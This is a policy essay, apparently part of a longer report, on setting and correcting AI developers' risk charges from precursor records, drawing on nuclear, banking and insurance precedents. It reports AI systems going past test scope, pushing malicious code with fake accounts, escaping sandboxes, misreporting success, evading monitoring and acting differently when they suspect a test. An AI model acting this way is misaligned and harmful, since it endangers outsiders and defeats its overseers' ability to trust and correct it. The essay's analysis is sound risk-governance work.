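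Models are harder to sort into groups than reactors. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If each group covered one doubling of the time horizon, starting at four hours, the model could belong in any of five groups. Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

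Some of this error may not matter, because an error that shifts all the models together leaves them in roughly the same groups. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A more serious limit is that a model more capable than any before it is in a group of its own, with no earlier events. The analyst can only extend the trend from the less capable groups and hope that no safeguard suddenly fails in between.

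A better response is to separate the parts of the record that depend on the model from the parts that do not. Anthropic traced its models' four break-ins to a testing setup that someone had connected to the open internet by mistake. People could make that mistake just as often with a stronger model. The calculation then has two factors:

break-ins per test setup = chance that people leave a gap × chance that the model uses it

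Suppose that five years of records show an unintended connection in 2 of every 1,000 setups, and that the newest model exploits such a connection 30% of the time. The expected rate is 6 break-ins per 10,000 setups. If the next model exploits it 60% of the time, the expected rate doubles to 12, but the analyst only has to update the exploitation rate and can keep the five years of data on human error. Past data also remain usable for any safeguard that works regardless of the model's ability, such as keeping a computer physically disconnected from every network.

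### Repairs alter the system behind the record

The dispute over the 1982 report showed that operators often fix the faults they report, which makes old failures a poor guide to the same equipment's later reliability. Basin and colleagues pointed out that eliminating a system's main cause of failure can make it up to ten times more reliable.

Keeping repaired faults in the count is a crude way to allow for faults that nobody has found yet. Point Beach and Kewaunee, for example, both removed the strainers that had clogged, so an analyst could argue for dropping both events from the feedwater estimate because neither could happen again in the same way. But the Kewaunee failure came 19 months after the nearly identical one at Point Beach, which had not led to a fix at the neighboring plant in time. An analyst who drops every failure once the fault is repaired will also end up with an almost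 clean record, even if new faults keep appearing.

AI testers can change their systems even faster. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for such tests. It has since stopped doing so and improved its sandboxes and monitoring, so the 21% rate comes from a test setup that AISI no longer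 uses.

However, AISI repaired only the test setup, not the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 still attacked frequently. The 21% is a poor estimate of how often AISI's future tests will affect outsiders, but it is still evidence of what the model does when it has an opportunity to attack.

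A repair to the model itself is harder to interpret. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire immediately but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The essay warns that training a model to pass a test for deception can also make it better at deceiving, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The incident count would fall whether the training had removed the fault or concealed it.

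A record can show whether repairs worked, which is the best reply to the problem they pose. The 1982 report included charts that plotted the cumulative share of failures against the cumulative share of operating time. The points lie near a straight line if failures occur at a constant rate, and the line bends if a repair lowers that rate. Basin and colleagues saw a paradox in the report, because its charts could reveal improvements that its accident rate did not take into account. They suggested adding data from after 1979 to check whether the changes made after Three Mile Island had helped each system. They also cautioned that charts based on few failures can mislead, and that mixing old and new plants can obscure a real trend.

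The same method could work for AI if the events are frequent enough. Suppose a company's agents escape their sandbox 12 times a year. The company repairs the sandbox, and the agents escape three times in the next six months while running the same number of agent-hours per month. If the repair had no effect, the company would expect six escapes in that time, and the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. If there are six escapes in the full year after the repair, the chance of so few falls to about 5%. But by then the newest models may have ten times the time horizon, so the analyst would also have to determine whether the repair or the new models caused the drop.

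### Many events with one cause

A thousand incidents may all come from a single fault, in which case they are weaker evidence than a thousand independent incidents would be. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one cause, such as the Browns Ferry fire, disables several pieces of equipment that are supposed to back each other up.

The simplest way to put this into a risk model is the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. Suppose that each of two generators fails 1 time in 100, and that 5% of those failures have a shared cause. The probability that both fail is then

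0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 6×10⁻⁴

This is about six times the 10⁻⁴ an analyst would get by assuming independence. Adding a third generator of the same kind would hardly help, because a shared cause that disables all three still has a probability of 5×10⁻⁴. For larger groups of equipment, modelers estimate separate shares for two components failing together, three together, and so on. They base these estimates on past failures, though Basin and colleagues warned that event reports can miss shared causes. Analysts can easily overlook the significance of a fault in a supporting system, such as compressed air or room ventilation, when it affects the safety equipment indirectly.

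Copies of one AI model have identical weights, so they all have the same faults. Their behavior still varies with the task and with chance, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much independent information a set of similar runs contains:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. If ρ is 0, 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 independent runs. They are equivalent to about 91 if ρ is 0.01, about 10 if ρ is 0.1, and one if ρ is 1. Even a million runs are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones if ρ is 0.1.

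A model could complete a million similar tasks without incident and still have a fault that a new kind of task triggers, perhaps in every copy of the model at once.

AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 came from a single evaluation, much as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in shared one flawed test. The runs give a reasonable idea of how often the model misbehaves there, but repeating the evaluation another thousand times would add little evidence about the model's behavior in other situations.

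An analyst can group events by cause and count each group once when estimating how often such causes arise. The events within a group are still useful for estimating what happens after a cause arises, such as what share of the agents join an attack. To learn more about how often causes arise, testers need different tasks and different models.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. Järviniemi and colleagues found failures similar to those of Mythos 5 in other companies' models. Such similarities make it harder to catch one company's mistakes with another company's model, but they also make the record of past incidents more useful, because an incident at one developer is evidence about the others.

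### Behavior in tests and in real use

Much of the record of past AI events comes from tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record could be very little evidence that it is safe. Suppose an analyst wants to rule out that a model misbehaves 5% of the time. If it behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving, so a clean record would be about 170 times as likely from a model that never misbehaves. Now suppose that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, which it does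 in 96% of tests, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. It would misbehave in only 0.2% of tests and have an 82% chance of getting through all 100. A clean record would then be only 1.2 times as likely from the model that never misbehaves.

The second calculation is a worst case, since a model can suspect a test without acting differently. The evidence on whether suspicion changes behavior is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

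In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its performance if the description was correct and substantially worsened it if the description was wrong. A record based on tests could therefore overstate the risk of some models and understate that of others.

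Developers have not yet published enough to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an automated judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

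As a result, even an improvement can be hard to explain. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement should carry over into real use if it came from better training, but it might not if the models merely recognized the test.

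Bad behavior in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested, although good behavior in that case deserves less weight. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation.

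Analysts can apply the same principle to the whole record by giving events from real use more weight than events from tests. Suppose a model has completed 1,000 tests and 200 comparable real tasks without an incident. If all 1,200 runs count equally, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.25% for the incident rate. If each test counts as a tenth of a real task, the record is equivalent to 300 real tasks and the limit rises to 1%. The weight of a tenth is arbitrary, but OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, which could eventually provide a basis for the weights.

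Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the evaluator Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. At these rates, each behavior would appear in about 170 sessions, which is enough to notice a substantial change in its rate from one model to the next.

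Real use seldom gives an agent the opportunity to do catastrophic harm. Released models also run with safeguards that testers often switch off, as they did in the hacking tests at AISI and at Anthropic's partner. Tests may therefore be the only evidence available for the later steps of an accident sequence.

### How far past events inform different harms

These problems are much worse for some kinds of AI harm than for others. The table starts with the harms that past events predict best.

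| Type of harm | Resemblance between past and future | What past events can support |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents in use, such as wrong drug doses or faulty code | Fairly good, if the data are recent | A rate that analysts update every few months |
| Common crimes, such as fraud | Partial, because criminals adapt | A recent rate and a short-term forecast |
| Rare attacks, such as one with a biological weapon | Poor, because earlier models may have lacked a necessary ability | Rates for early steps, such as attempts that safeguards block |
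| A first and only loss of control | Very poor, with no earlier case | Rates for early steps, and a search for missing sequences |

Frequent accidents happen to many users on many tasks, so they are less likely to share a single cause. Few of them come from tests. New models can still change the accident rate, but the resulting error in the estimate doesn't last long. If a developer reviews 8,600 sessions a month and a new model doubles a 2% failure rate, the monthly count of failures rises from about 170 to about 340, and the developer can correct its estimate within weeks.

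Criminal misuse depends on people as well as models. The number of people who want to commit fraud probably changes slowly, so past crime is a reasonable guide to how many will try. But each new model changes what they can achieve, and they can move to whichever product has the weakest safeguards. A company may therefore record fewer cases of misuse only because criminals have switched to another company's product. The record is even more limited for biological attacks. A hundred failed attempts with weak models would be of little help in predicting the result of the first attempt with a model that can replace a scarce expert.

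Irreversible loss of control is the hardest case because all of these problems apply at once, and nobody could make repairs and see whether they worked. The engineer writing for MIRI notes that there is no record of past cases to look up. Precursors can still show that an estimate is too low, for example if agents escape unnoticed far more often than the developer predicted. But a low rate of escapes cannot show that the risk is small, because the remaining safeguards have never been tested against a model capable of defeating them.

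Analysts therefore need evidence about future models as well as past events. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, discuss luck and merit in fields such as finance and politics, where a good outcome can hide a reckless decision. They distinguish between judging a system by its raw outcomes, by outcomes adjusted for risk, and by how it might adapt to new futures. An accident count is a raw outcome, and a precursor score is a form of risk adjustment. To assess a future, more capable model, a developer could have human experts play its part in an exercise and see whether the safeguards still work.

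## How a precursor record could raise or lower a risk charge

The NRC uses precursor scores to rank events and to inform its reports to Congress. A high score does not itself raise what a nuclear operator pays, and serious events affect an operator's costs mainly through extra inspections. Banking and workers' compensation insurance are closer precedents for correcting an AI developer's risk charge, because a firm's record in those fields changes how much capital it must hold or how much it pays in premiums.

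### What serious findings cost nuclear operators

The NRC puts each reactor in one of five performance categories, largely according to the colors of its inspection findings. A single White finding triggers a supplemental inspection, according to NRC guidance. The higher categories bring more oversight, and a reactor in the fifth has to shut down. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 US reactors were in the best category for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

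The NRC bills $337 an hour for inspectors' time in fiscal 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, so 100 extra hours cost about $34,000. The operator's own work costs far more. In 2013 a lifting rig collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and killed a worker, and the NRC later issued a Yellow finding for each of the plant's two reactors. It moved the plant to the fourth category in 2015. *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a financial filing by the plant's owner, Entergy, puts the extra cost of preparing for and supporting the inspection and improving the plant's performance at about $53 million in 2015 and $44 million in 2016. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, which also entered the fourth category in 2015, Entergy estimated direct costs of $45 million to $60 million.

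These costs are closer to a fixed price for entering the fourth category than to a charge on the estimated risk. Two Yellow findings add at most 2×10⁻⁴ to the probability of core damage, so $97 million would equal the expected harm only if an accident cost at least $485 billion. Pilgrim reached the fourth category because of repeated shutdowns and equipment failures that its operator had not properly corrected.

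The precursor record has also lowered a cost, but for the whole industry at once. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff argued for fewer inspections, partly because the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. They also cited declines in unplanned shutdowns and serious findings. The commissioners agreed in March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this and related changes, some of them still proposals, cut standard inspection hours by 38%. A typical two-reactor site now gets about 2,000 hours a year, so the cut would save its owner roughly $260,000 in fees. The staff acknowledged that the trend does not measure the performance of any single reactor.

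### How bank regulators correct a model

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much they need for their trading. A bank whose model understates the risk can hold less capital, just as an AI developer with a low risk estimate would pay a smaller charge. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, deals with this by checking the models against results, called backtesting.

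Each day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss counts as an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets a multiplier on the modeled capital requirement according to the number of exceptions:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase |
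|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

The increases are meant to correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the forecast 2% of the time instead of 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, raising the forecast by about 13% brings that rate back to 1%, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 does this. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* adds that extreme losses are often more common than a normal distribution implies, which also influenced the choice of multipliers.

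Even with 250 observations a year, the test is often wrong. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee found no single cutoff that kept both kinds of error low, so it created the amber zone, where supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information before they act.

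Some of the other rules would also suit an AI charge. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing that day's records. A supervisor can forbid a bank to use a model with severe problems. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with a standard formula instead. In March 2026 US regulators proposed rules to implement the Basel Committee's revised market risk framework, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026).

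However, backtesting has the same weakness as a precursor count. It checks losses that should happen two or three times a year, so a model can pass every year and still be badly wrong about the much rarer losses that ruin banks.

### Experience rating for employers

US employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work. The basic premium depends on the average losses of similar businesses. Insurers then multiply it by a factor that reflects the employer's own record. With a basic premium of $100,000 and a factor of 0.8, the employer pays $80,000. NCCI, the industry's rating organization, calculates this factor in most states and explains the method in *ABCs of Experience Rating*.

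The calculation generally covers three years of claims. It leaves out the most recent year because insurers need time to value the losses, so a 2021 premium depends on policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator could hardly wait that long, since models' time horizons can grow tenfold in a year.

The formula gives less weight to a small employer's record than to a large one's. A small firm might go years without a claim and then have one injury that costs several times all the premiums it has paid. Neither is strong evidence of how safe the firm is, so the formula limits both the discount for the claim-free years and the penalty for the injury.

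The formula also gives more weight to how often accidents happen than to how much they cost, because the cost of any one accident depends heavily on luck. In most states, the first $18,000 of each loss carries more weight than the rest. Ten injuries costing $5,000 each therefore count for $50,000 at the higher weight, while one injury costing $50,000 counts for only $18,000. The formula also caps how much of a very large loss counts.

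A regulator could count every precursor equally, then add a capped amount for any with a high score. The charge would then depend less on any one disputed score. But a few serious events account for most of the estimated risk in the nuclear record, so the cap would have to be high enough for such events to raise the charge substantially.

### A worked correction for an AI developer

Take an AI developer whose risk model predicts 2 precursors a year, each with 1 chance in 10,000 of becoming a catastrophe that costs $50 billion. If the charge equals the expected harm, the developer pays

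2 × 10⁻⁴ × $50 billion = $10 million a year

Six precursors then occur. If they are independent and the prediction of 2 was right, the Poisson probability of six or more is about 1.7%. The regulator has good reason to doubt the prediction, but it still needs a new estimate. Replacing 2 with 6 would discard whatever evidence the developer had for its prediction.

A Bayesian update combines the two. The regulator can describe its initial belief about the rate with a gamma distribution, which works as if someone had already observed a certain number of events over a certain number of years. If the prediction is worth one year of data, it counts as 2 events in 1 year. Adding the 6 events from the actual year gives

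new estimate = (2 + 6) / (1 + 1) = 4 precursors a year

The charge doubles to $20 million. If no precursors had occurred, the estimate would have fallen to (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, and the charge to $5 million.

The size of the correction depends on how much weight the prediction gets:

| Weight of the prediction | Charge after six precursors | Charge after none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months of data | $26 million | $2 million |
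| 1 year of data | $20 million | $5 million |
| 5 years of data | $13 million | $8 million |

A developer that privately expects more precursors than it predicted would want its prediction to carry a lot of weight. The regulator should therefore set the weight before the year begins and base it on the evidence behind the prediction. A prediction based on hundreds of staged escapes would deserve more weight than one based on the opinions of a few experts.

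The true rate remains very uncertain after either result. With a weight of one year, its 90% range is 2.0 to 6.6 precursors a year after six events, and 0.2 to 2.4 after none. The original estimate of 2 is at the bottom of the first range but well inside the second, so a year with no precursors is weaker evidence against the estimate than a year with six.

### When precursors and catastrophe risk do not move together

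Doubling the charge also assumes that the risk of catastrophe doubles when the rate of precursors doubles. In the formula, the rate changes from 2 to 4 while the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe stays at 10⁻⁴. The precursor count cannot confirm that this chance is constant, because it depends mostly on safeguards that the precursors never tested.

The assumption fails if the developer has simply become better at finding precursors, because the count then rises even though the danger has not. It also fails if all six precursors came from one faulty test setup, because they are then closer to one event than to six.

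The correction can even go in the wrong direction. If the developer trains its agents not to leave their sandboxes, escapes might fall from six a year to three. But if the remaining escapes come from more secretive agents, and each is five times as likely to end in catastrophe as an earlier one, the total risk is two and a half times what it was. A charge based on the number of escapes would still fall. Scoring each event could prevent this, but only if analysts realized that the remaining safeguards had become less effective.

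Precursors can also exceed the predicted number because the AI was used more than expected. If the developer runs three times as many agent-hours as it expected, its model implies six precursors instead of two. The model needs no correction, but the charge should triple because the total risk has tripled. The regulator should therefore have the developer state its prediction per agent-hour, correct that rate if necessary, and multiply it by the agent-hours actually run.

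### How much quiet should earn a reduction

Even if a developer's prediction of 2 precursors a year is correct, it has a 13.5% chance of recording none in a given year. With the one-year weight, about one accurate developer in seven would therefore have its charge halved through luck. Sornette and colleagues warn that rewarding success that comes largely from luck encourages gambling, especially when someone else bears the losses from failure. The warning applies here because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than a developer is able to pay.

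The Basel rules avoid this by giving no discount for a clean year. If the AI charge could likewise rise but never fall, a developer whose true rate was 2 would pay about 14% too much on average, because unlucky years would raise its charge and lucky years would not lower it. That might be an acceptable margin of safety, but a developer that made its systems safer than predicted would get no financial reward.

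A fairer rule is to require equally strong evidence for lowering the charge and for raising it. At a predicted rate of 2 precursors a year, two consecutive years without one have a 1.8% chance, which makes them about as surprising as six precursors in one year. Under this rule, a reduction takes much longer to justify when the predicted events are rarer. If the model predicts one precursor every five years, two in a single year also have a 1.8% chance and are strong evidence that the predicted rate is too low. A run without precursors would have to last 20 years to be equally surprising.

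The US nuclear industry has asked for much quicker rewards. According to Power Magazine, it wanted at least 25% fewer inspection hours for better-performing plants. Its trade association suggested these could be plants with no result worse than Green in the past 12 months. But precursors now average about 0.08 per reactor-year, so even a reactor with ten times the average rate would have a 46% chance of having none in a given year. A contributor to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) opposed similar proposals to soften the response to White findings, arguing that minor findings can be early signs of larger problems, as they were at Pilgrim.

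A threshold set by the Basel method would also miss many bad predictions. For a predicted rate of 2 precursors a year, the amber zone would begin at five and the red zone at nine. A developer whose true rate was 4 would have a 63% chance of staying in the green zone in any one year. At a true rate of 6, the chance would still be 29%, so a green result should not earn a discount.

Developers can earn reductions faster through tests. If a developer stages 60 escapes without warning its monitoring team and the team catches them all, then by the rule of three the team's failure rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence. If the risk model had assumed 20%, the regulator could lower the estimated chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, and the charge with it, within a few weeks. The staged escapes would have to resemble real ones, and the developer would need to repeat them as its models improved.

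### Past charges or only later ones

Under both precedents, corrections apply only to what the firm holds or pays from then on. An employer with many injuries pays more for its next policy but owes nothing extra on the old one. This makes costs easier to plan and spares a firm from a large bill for what may have been bad luck.

It also rewards a developer for starting with a low estimate. If the developer in the example knows that its true rate is 6 a year but predicts 2, it pays $10 million in the first year instead of $30 million. After six precursors, the second year's charge rises only to $20 million. Because new models arrive every few months, the developer could make a new low prediction for each one, and its charge would never catch up with its true risk.

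US nuclear insurance includes a retrospective charge. If an accident causes more harm than the plant's own insurance covers, the operator of every US reactor has to pay a share of the rest, whether or not it was at fault. Entergy gives a maximum of about $127 million per reactor per accident as of 2017, payable at about $19 million a year. This charge spreads the cost of a known loss, whereas a retrospective AI charge based on precursors would have to rest on an uncertain estimate. The AI charge would also make hiding an event more profitable, because each report would raise the charge for two years instead of one.

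A deposit would reduce the incentive to predict too few precursors. The developer could pay $20 million at the start, half as the charge and half as a reserve. The regulator would return the reserve with interest if the precursors matched the prediction, and keep it if six occurred. A developer that had withheld evidence against its own prediction should owe the full difference, because the low charge would not have been an honest mistake.

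### A charge that pays developers to report less

The main objection to the scheme is that a developer can lower its charge by reporting fewer precursors. In the worked example, each additional report raises the next year's estimate by half a precursor, which costs the developer $2.5 million. If outsiders discover one hidden event in ten, and the developer then owes the $2.5 million plus a fine, the fine has to exceed $22.5 million for reporting to cost less on average than hiding. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million.

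If each event carried a charge, a developer could pay less by keeping fewer logs or searching them less often, then truthfully reporting that it knows of no escapes. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching old records, and such a charge would have given it a reason not to look. The charge would then raise less revenue, and analysts would also lose the events that reveal accident sequences missing from risk estimates.

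Workers' compensation insurers have had the same problem. Employers sometimes paid for an injured worker's medical treatment themselves to keep the claim off their record. In most states the formula now counts only 30% of a claim that involved medical costs alone, which NCCI says gives employers less incentive to leave such claims unreported.

### Protection for prompt reports

The usual remedy is to protect those who report, as NASA's aviation reporting system does in the US. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to this protection and partly to the fact that the aviation regulator involved the industry early in designing it. Most reports come from individuals, such as pilots, who worry about their own licenses.

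A risk charge makes it harder to offer the anonymity that NASA gives, because a regulator cannot bill a company for an event that it cannot connect to that company. AI developers' employees could still use an anonymous system, since an engineer who reports an escape does not pay the charge and could report it without the company's approval. The reports would help analysts find new accident sequences and help inspectors decide where to look, but analysts could not calculate a reliable event rate from them.

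A partial version would follow the insurers and give a developer's prompt reports less influence on its charge. With the same 70% discount, each additional reported precursor would cost the developer $0.75 million instead of $2.5 million, while hidden events that outsiders found would still cost the full amount. Reporting would then cost no more than hiding, even without a fine, if outsiders found at least 30% of the hidden events. However, the charge would respond less to the true risk. Six promptly reported precursors would raise it by 30%, to $13 million, when the evidence supports $20 million.

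### Charging for events that outsiders find

If the charge depends only on what outside inspectors discover, a developer can't lower it by leaving an event out of its reports, but it can by making events harder to discover, for example by restricting the inspectors' access or keeping poor logs. The Basel rule on missing data suggests a response. If a developer monitors only 80% of its agent-hours and inspectors find four escapes in those hours, the same rate over all its agent-hours would give five. The regulator could count the unmonitored hours at double the observed rate, for a total of six, so that keeping better records would lower the developer's charge.

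The number of events recorded also depends on how thoroughly inspectors search. Inspectors who examined a random tenth of a developer's transcripts would have a 53% chance of missing all six escapes in a year. Sampling works well for behavior that happens hundreds of times a year, but finding rare precursors requires searching nearly all the transcripts.

The NRC's recent cut in inspections raises the same concern. Eight of the ten precursor scores for 2024 came from inspection findings. If inspectors now spend 38% less time at the plants, they may find fewer faults, and the precursor count could fall again without any gain in safety. Any drop in the count should be smaller than 38%, because the staff's plan keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site and operators find many faults in their own tests. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver writes that the agency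 could readjust the program if it sees a significant decline in safety. But the agency would take longer to notice such a decline with fewer inspections.

If a developer's risk charge depends on what outsiders discover, the amount of searching must stay steady, or the charge must at least be corrected for changes in it. The inspectors also need a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad year.

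### Separating scoring from charging

Another proposal is to have one organization score the events and a different one set the charge. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from events and for punishing companies. They note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. An agency with no regulatory role has less reason to avoid them.

Having one body score precursors and another collect the charge protects the quality of the scores. An agency that did both might favor high scores to raise revenue, or low ones to avoid a fight with the industry. The NRC's commissioners had a similar worry when they insisted on keeping the precursor program independent of licensing.

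Having a separate organization calculate the score does much less to encourage reporting. A developer that knows a high score will raise its charge has the same reason to hide the event, whoever calculates the score. Only a barrier between the two bodies would remove that reason, such as a rule that the scoring organization never tells the charging agency which company had which event. The charging agency would then know only the industry total.

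Shielding developers from every consequence of their precursors would defeat the purpose of a risk charge, which is supposed to make them more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10%. Fear of consequences may have made the companies more careful.

### Correcting the model for the whole industry

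The regulator could instead use every developer's precursors to correct a shared risk model. Suppose that five developers of equal size each expect 2 precursors a year, so the industry expects 10. An additional report still costs $2.5 million in total, but the five companies split it, so the one that reports the event pays only $0.5 million. If outsiders find one hidden event in ten, a fine of $4.5 million is now enough to remove the financial incentive to hide an event, compared with $22.5 million before.

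Pooling also makes the test more sensitive. For an expected total of 10, the amber zone would begin at 15 precursors. If the true rate were twice as high as predicted, the industry would have about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone, compared with 63% for a single developer. These figures assume that the developers' precursors are independent, but a shared fault could make that assumption false.

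The price gives developers less reason to prevent precursors, because preventing one saves a developer $0.5 million instead of $2.5 million. The safest company also pays as much as the most reckless one. Insurers adopted experience rating to address the same problem. NCCI explains that if premiums reflected only group averages, insurers could seek out employers with lower-than-expected costs and avoid the others.

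The regulator can restore some of the difference between companies' charges without going back to self-reported events. The pooled record would set the rate at which precursors begin, and tests of each developer's own safeguards would set the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. If the industry's rate rose from 2 to 4 precursors a year per developer, a company whose safeguards performed as the model assumed would pay $20 million. A company that cut the chance of a precursor becoming a catastrophe from 10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁵, and showed it in staged tests run by outsiders, would still pay $10 million. Outsiders can test only some of the safeguards this way, so the regulator would keep using the experts' agreed figure for the last ones. But a developer could lower its charge much more by improving its monitoring than by hiding an escape.
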